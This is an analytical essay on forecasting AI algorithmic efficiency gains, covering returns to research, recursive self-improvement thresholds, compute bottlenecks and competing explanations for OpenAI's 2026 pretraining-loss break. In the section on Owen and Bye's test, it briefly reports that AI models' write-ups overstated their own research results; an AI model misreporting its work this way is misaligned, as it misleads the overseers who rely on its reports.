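Hardware utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, can't exceed 100%. A developer at 40% can gain at most 2.5×, and one at 55% can gain at most 1.8×. The gains from using less precise numbers are limited too. Halving the number of bits can roughly double a chip's speed, but a developer who already uses 4-bit numbers has only two halvings left. Both limits affect the time and cost of training, but not efficiency gains measured in FLOP.

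When one source of efficiency gains reaches its limit, overall progress slows only by that source's share. Suppose the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls 3× a year at constant hardware prices, and better hardware utilisation contributes a factor of 1.2. Utilisation that starts at 40% would reach its 100% ceiling in about five years. Progress would then slow from 3× to 2.5× a year if the other sources continued at the same pace. For the overall rate to fall much further, several large sources would have to run out at about the same time without new ones replacing them.

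## Forecasting from research effort and compute

A forecaster can shrink or damp a growth rate without knowing what produced it. Another approach is to model the number of researchers looking for better methods, the computing power they have for experiments, and how much of the work AI does for them. A straight-line projection is a special case of this model that holds as long as these inputs keep growing at their recent pace.

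### Returns to research

Economists describe how efficiency responds to effort with a number called the returns to research, r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the effort spent so far, multiplies efficiency by 2^r. When effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time, cumulative effort grows at that rate too, so

r = (logarithmic growth of efficiency) ÷ (logarithmic growth of effort)

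Suppose effort doubles and efficiency triples every year. Then r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. If effort later doubles only every two years, it grows 1.41× a year, and the efficiency gain falls to 1.41^1.6, or about 1.7× a year.

The fall takes several years, because cumulative effort keeps growing quickly for a while after hiring slows. With the same r, the gains would be:

| Research effort from now on | Gain in the first year | Gain in the fifth year | Five-year gain |
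|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every year | 3.0× | 3.0× | 243× |
| Doubles every two years | 2.6× | 1.8× | 40× |
| Stays at today's level | 2.3× | 1.3× | 11× |

A forecaster who watched only the efficiency record would see 2.6× after the first year of slower hiring and could easily attribute the difference to noise.

### Estimates of r

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put r at about 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They take efficiency gains of 3× a year from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study and assume that research effort also tripled each year. Their measure of effort combines researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that help with research, each weighted by its share of spending. This assumes that companies divide their budgets sensibly, so that each input's share of spending reflects its contribution. Staff at leading companies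 grew 2× to 3× a year and the stock of chips about 3.3×, but no company publishes these spending shares.

Both growth rates are uncertain, so r is too:

| Efficiency gain per year | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Byrnes, core algorithms only) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10× (Anson Ho's best guess) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

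Published estimates of r also fall on both sides of 1, according to Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI. Some of them rely on the 3× figure, which Ho now considers too low.

AI's own contribution to research can instead make the estimated returns too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anyone who measures effort by headcount misses that growth and attributes its results to high returns.

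### Why 1 is the threshold

Suppose AI can do all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Research then proceeds twice as fast. But each new doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r), so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1):

- At r = 1.6, each doubling takes 77% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates.
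- At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and progress slows.

Cunningham and colleagues call the first case self-sustaining acceleration, because progress speeds up without more human researchers or chips. If the first doubling took six months and r stayed at 1.6, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 26 months, so r would have to fall at some point.

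AI does only part of the research today, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. Acceleration sustains itself if

r × (increase in research effort per unit of AI ability) × (increase in ability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and efficiency and effort in natural logarithms. Across models, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points, and they assume that multiplying efficiency by e does the same. With r = 1, each extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

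The best available evidence suggests a smaller increase. By February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That implies a gain of (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think 4× is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is below the threshold but getting stronger.

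That conclusion depends heavily on r. If efficiency improves 10× a year while effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the reported 9%. If the true productivity gain was 2×, the reported 9% drops to about 4% per point, below either threshold. In a note on the paper, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR (July 2026) called the calibration a very loose first draft and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

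### What happens if compute stops growing

Efficiency gains from scale-dependent methods such as the Transformer stop growing when training runs stop getting larger. Suppose efficiency rises 3× a year, and growth in compute contributes a factor of 1.6, roughly the yearly increase in the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. If training compute stayed fixed, efficiency would rise about 1.9× a year, or 23× over five years instead of 243×.

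Forethought makes a similar comparison using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. As training compute grew, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have halved about every 13 months, which is also a gain of about 1.9× a year. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from the switch to Transformers, which developers can make only once.

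Separating out the effect of compute also lowers r. If effort doubles each year and research contributes only 1.9× of the 3× gain, r is about 0.9 instead of 1.6, just below the threshold. Ho objects that existing models of self-improving AI attribute efficiency gains to research effort, sometimes together with compute for experiments, and leave out the growth of training runs.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with most of the rest going to experiments. Some methods look useless until someone tries them at scale. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, and its value became clear only as models grew. Conversely,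 Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

Tom Davidson replied to Josephson that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most researchers had a few years ago. If so, the progress Davidson cites also depended on growing compute.

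Whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of experimental compute is an open question. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer it with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave different results. One difficulty is that nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must get bigger as training runs do. If they must, a fixed stock of chips allows fewer useful experiments every year, however many AI researchers there are to design them.

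### Could better data or new methods avoid the limit?

The usual reply to the compute argument is that researchers could find improvements that need no extra training compute. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a company can manage with less compute. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. But Josephson judges that DeepSeek's most effective techniques work best at large scale, so the case is little evidence about whether progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

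Better data is a stronger candidate. Ho notes that models improved a lot in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering web text gives a one-time gain, whereas companies can keep making new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI could help design them. If most of the recent gains came from such tasks, freezing training compute would slow progress much less than the pretraining experiments suggest.

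Forethought adds that scale-dependence could even make future gains larger. With each increase in compute, methods that did nothing at smaller scales may start to work. Good methods also become easier to notice, since a Transformer that beats the LSTM 100-fold stands out even when implemented badly. On this view, a company that reached very large scale before its compute stopped growing might still have many untried methods. The argument is speculative because it concerns methods that nobody has found.

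Ho doubts that large gains at fixed compute are easy to find, because if they were, researchers would probably have found them already. After reviewing the evidence, he considers runaway software progress less likely than he did before, but he still sees about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year if AI research were automated. At a constant 10× a year, a gain that large would take five years.

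### AI as a researcher

If AI is already speeding up research, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR looked for this in August 2026 in public records from three fields:

- **Software vulnerabilities.** Discoveries rose sharply. The cURL project disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. OpenSSL went from 6 to 39 by early August. AI accounted for most of the increase in both.
- **Mathematics.** Discoveries probably sped up, though METR found this hard to measure. New combinatorics papers on one widely used preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists.
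- **Algorithms and software speed.** None of seven series showed a clear acceleration. In the NanoGPT speedrun, AI had made five credited contributions, which added a fairly small share of the total gain.

The third result is the most relevant to efficiency forecasts, though one of the seven series has changed since August. METR had recorded an upper bound of 2.3713 on the matrix multiplication exponent. In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster method that lowers the bound to 2.25, and outside researchers have since re-proved the result, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. This drop is far larger than all the improvements from 2010 to 2024 combined. In November OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, and formalised the exponent in the proof checker Lean. The exponent describes very large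 matrices, however, so the discovery doesn't necessarily make training cheaper.

Public records also omit what companies don't publish, and METR thinks this gap could hide an acceleration in training methods. The few internal results that companies have published show modest gains. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system sped up one important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

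In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could make a discovery of this kind by themselves. They chose a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes, and asked models that had never seen it to find something as good. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique. The test is narrow because it covers a single invention, and the human result is a selected case because a failed idea would not have been chosen for the test.

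The models do much better on routine work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so 46% is not the share of all such research that AI can do.

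Other measures of output point the same way. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex project added very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa infers that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic attributed most of a recent speed-up to AI's help with research.

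How long such a boost lasts depends partly on which improvements AI finds. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that several prominent researchers think AI is still picking only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements. If those researchers are right, the first agents good enough to help would produce a burst of gains, followed by slower progress until a more capable model could find harder improvements. A forecaster who measured growth during the burst would extrapolate too high a rate.

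### Models that combine the inputs

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, is the most detailed of the current models, with 33 parameters. It models the automation of coding and then gains in AI's "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. It allows time horizons, and with them efficiency, to grow faster than exponentially before AI takes over coding, so its path can curve above a straight line early on. That curvature is hard to estimate, and Kwa found that changing the one parameter that controls it could move the projected arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2049.

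Kwa built a model with eight parameters, partly to avoid this sensitivity, and published it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its central equation is

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is algorithmic efficiency and S′ is how fast it rises. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half the work has the same effect as doubling the staff. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and a larger β means new improvements get harder to find more quickly. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve in effective compute and never quite reaches 100%.

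In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ is about 0.69. At these values, raising the automated share from 50% to 99%, which has the same effect as having 50 times as many researchers, speeds up research only 2.3-fold (50^0.21). Tenfold growth in compute speeds it up 4.9-fold (10^0.69).

The feedback in Kwa's model is also too weak to sustain itself. As f approaches 100%, L/(1 − f) grows as S^v, where v is the speed at which efficiency turns into automation, so the strength of the feedback is αv/β. With compute and human staff held fixed, growth keeps accelerating only if αv/β exceeds 1. It reaches only 0.78 even when every parameter is at the most favourable end of its range.

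Efficiency in Kwa's model therefore grows very fast but gradually falls behind a constant growth rate. Growth starts at 5× a year in January 2026, which would compound to about 2 million× by the start of 2035. Most simulations end up between 1,000× and 10 million×. AI's help roughly makes up for two slowdowns in the model. Growth in staff drops to 10% a year after 2029, and growth in compute drops from 2.6× a year to 2× and then lower. Without AI's help, efficiency would fall much further behind.

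Kwa calls the inputs to this forecast "basically educated guesses". He also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The median date of 2032 for 99% automation is most sensitive to β and v. It hardly changes with the balance between labour and compute, since both grow quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues' model can produce a spurt, in which growth rises above the line for a while and then returns to it or falls below. In their example, training has two necessary parts, and AI improves only one of them. If both parts use the same amount of compute at first, cutting one part's compute to a tenth improves overall efficiency by 1.8×, and eliminating it improves efficiency by 2×. Further progress then depends on the part AI can't improve. In a small real example of this effect, AlphaEvolve produced a 23% gain on one operation but a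 1% gain overall.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate ability at AI research from ability at other work. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, while economically useful skills advance more slowly for lack of suitable data. Algorithmic efficiency would then rise above its trend with much less effect on the abilities that many forecasters want to predict. Economically useful skills can also feed back into AI research, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. They leave this feedback out of their calibration because they expect it to work more slowly.

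In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) questions the assumption, shared by most of these models, that any number of researchers can usefully work at once. With today's tools, for example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. If two teams do the same experiment, the second adds almost nothing. Many steps must also wait for earlier ones, as when a researcher needs the result of one training run to plan the next.

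Trammell adds a limit on how much research effort people and machines can use at one time, which rises as tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. Even if r is above 1, there are three possible outcomes after AI takes over research:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
- If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but later.
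- If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, the growth rate may jump once and then stay constant. On a logarithmic plot this is a new, steeper straight line.

Past growth rates can't show which outcome to expect, because human researchers have rarely been numerous enough to reach the limit. AI researchers may be easier to coordinate, since they can share code and experiment logs instantly and need no training to join a project. But they also tend to share biases, so a thousand copies of one model may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people. Trammell suggests measuring the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and the same amount of time. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work would show how much research effort is usable today, and rerunning the test with better coordination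 tools would show how fast that amount can grow.

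## Judging an apparent change of trend: the 2026 pretraining data

When a series suddenly speeds up, a forecaster has to decide whether to project the old rate, the new rate or one in between. The choice makes an unusually large difference with OpenAI's pretraining data. In Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's analysis for METR, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

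### What OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each one as a base model, meaning after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. It tested them all on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of the training data.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. The last column converts each loss into the average probability of the right token.

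| Model or level | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Code is more predictable than most web text, so these losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.97.

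The loss fell very unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The main exception in that period was GPT-4.5, a much larger model from early 2025, whose loss was close to that of GPT-5.5 about a year later. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

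### How a two-segment fit works

Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date, T:

L(t) = a − b₁t, up to T

L(t) = a − b₁T − b₂(t − T), after T

L is the loss and t is the release date. The fit estimates four numbers: the starting level a, the slopes b₁ and b₂, and the date T. The usual method is to try many values of T, find the best lines for each, and keep the one with the smallest total squared error.

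Four numbers are a lot to estimate from at most 13 points. Cotra and colleagues also plotted OpenAI's newest internal model but left it out of the fit, so the new slope depends on models from about nine months. If the first and last of those points determined the line, an error of 0.02 in one of them would change the slope by about 0.027 a year. The same error over the three years before the break would change the slope by only 0.006 a year.

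The old slope has a different weakness, which is that it depends on where the series starts. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, so the old "trend" is closer to one early drop followed by a long plateau. Starting the series at GPT-4 would bring the old slope nearer to zero and make the ratio much higher. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR puts the ratio at roughly 4 to 10, depending on how the trend is fitted. The difference between the slopes, about 0.13 a year, is more stable than the ratio because calculating it doesn't involve dividing by a number close to zero.

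### Testing whether a break is real

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit doesn't prove that the trend changed. One common test is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each extra number that a model has to estimate:

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of points, S is the total squared error and k is the number of estimated parameters. A lower BIC is better. Adding a break requires estimating a second slope and a date, so k rises by two. With 13 points, the break lowers the BIC if it cuts the squared error by more than about a third. If the true trend were a single line, random scatter would produce a cut that large roughly one time in six, counting the date as an ordinary parameter. The actual rate is probably higher because the fit searches for the best date.

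Epoch AI used a stricter procedure to study the acceleration of 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length:

1. **Prepare the data in several ways.** One version fills in the days between record-setting models, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress.
2. **Fit several kinds of curve.** Epoch AI compared eight, including a single line, a line with a break, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and curves that steepen continuously.
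3. **Predict data left out of the fit.** It fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the following six months, added one more model and repeated the process.
4. **Remove points.** It dropped each observation in turn to see whether a different curve would have won.

On the three measures that had sped up, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could establish that progress had sped up but not give a precise new rate.

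It's too early to apply the third step to OpenAI's loss data. Epoch AI published its analysis in April 2026, well over a year after the first reasoning models, but OpenAI's break is only nine months old. If a forecaster fits the new slope to the first few models after February 2026, very few are left to test its predictions. The fall is large enough that random scatter probably doesn't explain all of it, but the data so far would look almost the same whether the slope had changed permanently or a one-time drop had been spread over several releases.

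### Why loss alone doesn't give an efficiency gain

Loss can fall because a developer found better methods or because it used more compute. In the scaling law L − E = k × C^(−γ), better methods lower k and a bigger training run raises C. OpenAI published the loss (L) but not the training compute (C). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data but asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the two causes.

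The scaling law does say something about effective compute, which combines both. If effective compute grows at a logarithmic rate g, then

yearly fall in loss = γ × g × (L − E)

The same growth in effective compute therefore produces smaller and smaller falls as the loss approaches its floor, E. Nobody outside OpenAI knows E for this test, though it must be below the lowest loss so far. The next table uses three possible values of E and an exponent of 0.18, from the corrected Chinchilla constants. The old slope is measured at a loss of 0.91 and the new one at 0.80.

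| Assumed floor E | Yearly growth in effective compute, old slope | Yearly growth in effective compute, new slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2× | 6× |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 18× |
| 0.6 | 1.5× | 79× |

The old slope looks more unusual than the new one. Training compute grew 4× to 5× a year at leading developers, so with an efficiency gain of 3× a year, effective compute would grow at least 12× a year. The new slope is broadly consistent with that. The old slope implies that effective compute grew no more than 1.5× a year, and halving the exponent would only raise this to about 2×. The exponent comes from web text, so the exact figures may be wrong for code, but 2× is far below 12×.

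One possible reason is that OpenAI was not putting its growing compute and better methods into larger base models between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI could have reached a lower loss sooner by training a bigger model. If this is the reason, progress before the break was unusually slow, and the ratio of 7.1 compares it with a fairly ordinary rate.

### Three explanations

Each of the main explanations for the break makes different predictions:

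| Explanation | Loss in 2027 | Other evidence that should appear |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up research | Keeps falling fast, possibly faster | Less compute needed for a fixed loss, and many of the new methods found with AI's help |
| Delayed research and scaling arrived together | Falls more slowly once the backlog runs out | Much larger training runs in 2026, and methods that date from 2024 and 2025 |
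| The measurement is misleading | Depends on the flaw | A smaller break, or none, on other text or in loss per character |

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the online forum LessWrong, argues that public information already explains most of the jump. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before that, which gw calls common knowledge. Once OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply a two-year backlog of ordinary human research and use the large stock of compute that had built up.

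gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which would put that model five to six months after Spud. Outside estimates of the length of the largest training runs are three to four months, so OpenAI had time for a few progressively larger runs, possibly overlapping. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but considers it the default explanation until someone shows a better one, and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

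This account also explains better than the other two why the old slope was so low. However, it relies on reports about OpenAI's problems and on guesses about which model is which.

**AI-assisted research.** AI was already helping OpenAI's researchers in early 2026, but it was much less capable than it was later that year. The success rate of the company's agents on research tasks doubled between March and October. A model released in March would also have used methods chosen before its training run began, probably in 2025. AI's help therefore explains the later part of the decline better than its start.

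Pachocki expects the biggest effect to come later. He wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects AI itself to contribute to those discoveries. If Pachocki is right, the loss could fall faster than it did in 2026, even if a backlog caused the break in trend.

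The apparent change of trend may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokeniser, and OpenAI introduced another with GPT-4o in 2024. A tokeniser with longer tokens splits the same text into fewer of them, so each token is harder to predict and the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse.

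Suppose the new tokeniser produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code. A later model with a measured loss of 0.90 would have scored about 0.855 with the old tokeniser, so the plateau after GPT-4 would hide an improvement of 0.045. Spreading that improvement over the years before the break would raise the old slope from 0.022 to about 0.036. The new slope would be about 0.148 on the old scale, so the ratio of the new slope to the old would fall from 7 to about 4. But the tokeniser changed in 2024, so that change can't have caused a fall that began in 2026. Another new tokeniser in early 2026 could have caused a single drop, but not a continuing decline.

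Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, but Mowshowitz himself doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, but every model predicted the same text, so much of the random error shifts all the scores in the same direction and cancels out in comparisons. A bigger risk is that a small test set may not represent other kinds of text.

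Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code more than their loss in general. Ivanov provides some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 reasoning models, from January 2025 to July 2026, on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and adjusted for differences between tokenisers. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. All 19 models have public weights, though, so the test doesn't rule out a change in OpenAI's mix of training data in early 2026.

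A backlog seems the best explanation for the start of the break, and AI's help could account for a growing share of the progress since then. The tokeniser change may have exaggerated the ratio, but it can't explain the break.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports that METR then updated its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. METR cautions that the companies used different test data, so their curves can't be compared directly.

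That pattern is some evidence for the backlog explanation. If AI's help were the main cause, a company with similarly capable coding agents should show a break of similar size, rather than the smaller one we'd expect from a company that hadn't stalled if OpenAI was just catching up. But Anthropic's curve is also consistent with some real acceleration at both companies.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, also quotes Anthropic as stating that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that many used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones may have used more. An upper limit for most models isn't enough to calculate a yearly efficiency gain, which would require each model's compute and loss.

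### Why the capability indexes show no break

According to Techkoll, METR found no break around February 2026 in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or in its own similar index, the METR Capability Index, which Kinniment and colleagues cover in their November update. Both indices measure what finished models can do, so they might be expected to show a break if the base models improved so suddenly.

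Capability has risen before with almost no change in pretraining loss. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on ECI. Epoch AI puts progress at the frontier at 16.6 ECI points a year, so the 22-point difference is more than a year of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also says that large-scale reinforcement learning in general raised ECI scores a great deal but barely changed the loss.

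To estimate how much progress of this kind there is, Ivanov predicted each open model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is about half the rate for the best open models, which improved by 13.3 points a year.

METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation for the missing break in a research note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use a longer output, for instance by reasoning in steps. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Both indexes let models write at length, so better use of long outputs can raise scores even when the loss hardly changes. METR describes such notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

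The hypothesis explains why the scores rose while the loss was flat. But it can explain why they didn't rise faster once the loss began falling only if progress in using long outputs slowed at about the same time in 2026, and by about enough to offset the effect of the falling loss. One could test this by giving all of OpenAI's models the same tasks with a very short limit on output. If the hypothesis is right, the trend in those scores should change in early 2026.

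Another, simpler possibility is that the effect was too small to see. Suppose the loss was nearly flat before the break, so its fall added only 1 point a year to OpenAI's scores, and that it added 7 points a year afterwards. Over nine months, the extra gain would be 4.5 points, on top of the 12 points expected from the usual trend. With so few models and such noisy scores, an analyst could easily miss it. If the falling loss had been adding 6 points a year before the break, a sevenfold increase would have added 27 extra points in nine months, which would have been obvious.

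### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a break in a different trend, the growth of models' abilities. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it.

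dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores in several ways to see how much the result depends on the choice of lines. A one-time jump with the arrival of the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. Starting the faster line ten weeks after the first Mythos model gives 1.69 times. dprkay's own view is that the rate was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached about 2 times only recently.

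METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. dprkay lists other possible causes, including hiring, which 2 of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment named as one of the biggest factors. Random error is another possibility, since the uncertainty around each score is large. One Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation that didn't involve AI, but the published version omits it.

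nostalgebraist raised a further objection, about timing, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments. Responding to METR's assessment, nostalgebraist looked at each company's ECI scores separately. The slope for the best models overall roughly doubled in the second half of 2024 because OpenAI, whose models led the field at the time, sped up. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead.

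On this reading, each company sped up once, at a different time, rather than the whole field doubling its rate twice and reaching four times the original trend. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break couldn't be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later than at OpenAI. Few people credited coding agents with the 2024 break, because agents were still too weak.

The loss curves fit this argument fairly well. Reinforcement learning barely changes the loss, so a late start on it would raise Anthropic's ability scores without causing a sharp break in its loss curve. But METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, and both the late start and AI's help with research could have contributed. In 2027, Anthropic's scores should rise at a steady rate if the late start was the cause, but should keep accelerating if the cause was AI's help, since the models would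 be getting better at research.

Reinforcement learning can't explain OpenAI's 2026 break, because that break is in the loss. OpenAI's 2024 break was the reverse, with ability scores rising faster while the loss stayed nearly flat. A forecaster who treated all three breaks as repeated observations of the same acceleration would overstate the evidence for it.

### What each slope implies for 2027

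The forecasts below start from a loss of 0.76 at the end of 2026. This is an approximation, because OpenAI's newest unreleased model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Assumption | Loss in mid-2027 | Loss at the end of 2027 | Reaches 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old slope returns (0.022 a year) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 2029 |
| Partial return, to the average for 2022 to 2026 (0.058 a year) | 0.73 | 0.70 | Around the end of 2027 |
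| Effective compute keeps growing at its 2026 rate | 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.67 | Mid-2027 |
| The new slope continues (0.156 a year) | 0.68 | 0.60 | Spring 2027 |

The second row is based on the backlog explanation. If progress that would normally have come in 2024 and 2025 was delayed, the average over the whole record is a better guide than either slope. The loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, an average of 0.058 a year. Shrinking the new slope toward the old one, with the same ρ of 0.3 as in earlier examples, gives almost the same rate, 0.062 a year.

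The third row is the closest to a straight-line extrapolation of efficiency. It holds the growth factor of effective compute constant, so the loss falls less each year as it approaches its floor. The range covers floors from 0.3 to 0.6. The last row instead extends the line on METR's chart. This is a much bolder forecast than it looks, because with a floor of 0.5, effective compute would have to grow about 170-fold in 2027, compared with 18-fold a year in 2026. The line also can't continue for long, since it would reach a loss of zero, or perfect prediction, in less than five years.

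A partial return seems the most reasonable central forecast, but the third row is a serious possibility. The old slope is the least likely of the four to hold, because it comes from a period when OpenAI's base models hardly improved and nothing in Pachocki's post suggests that the company plans to stop there. Ability could also improve without a fall in loss. If Ivanov's estimate for open models applied to OpenAI, its ECI scores would rise by about 7 points in 2027 even if the loss stayed the same.

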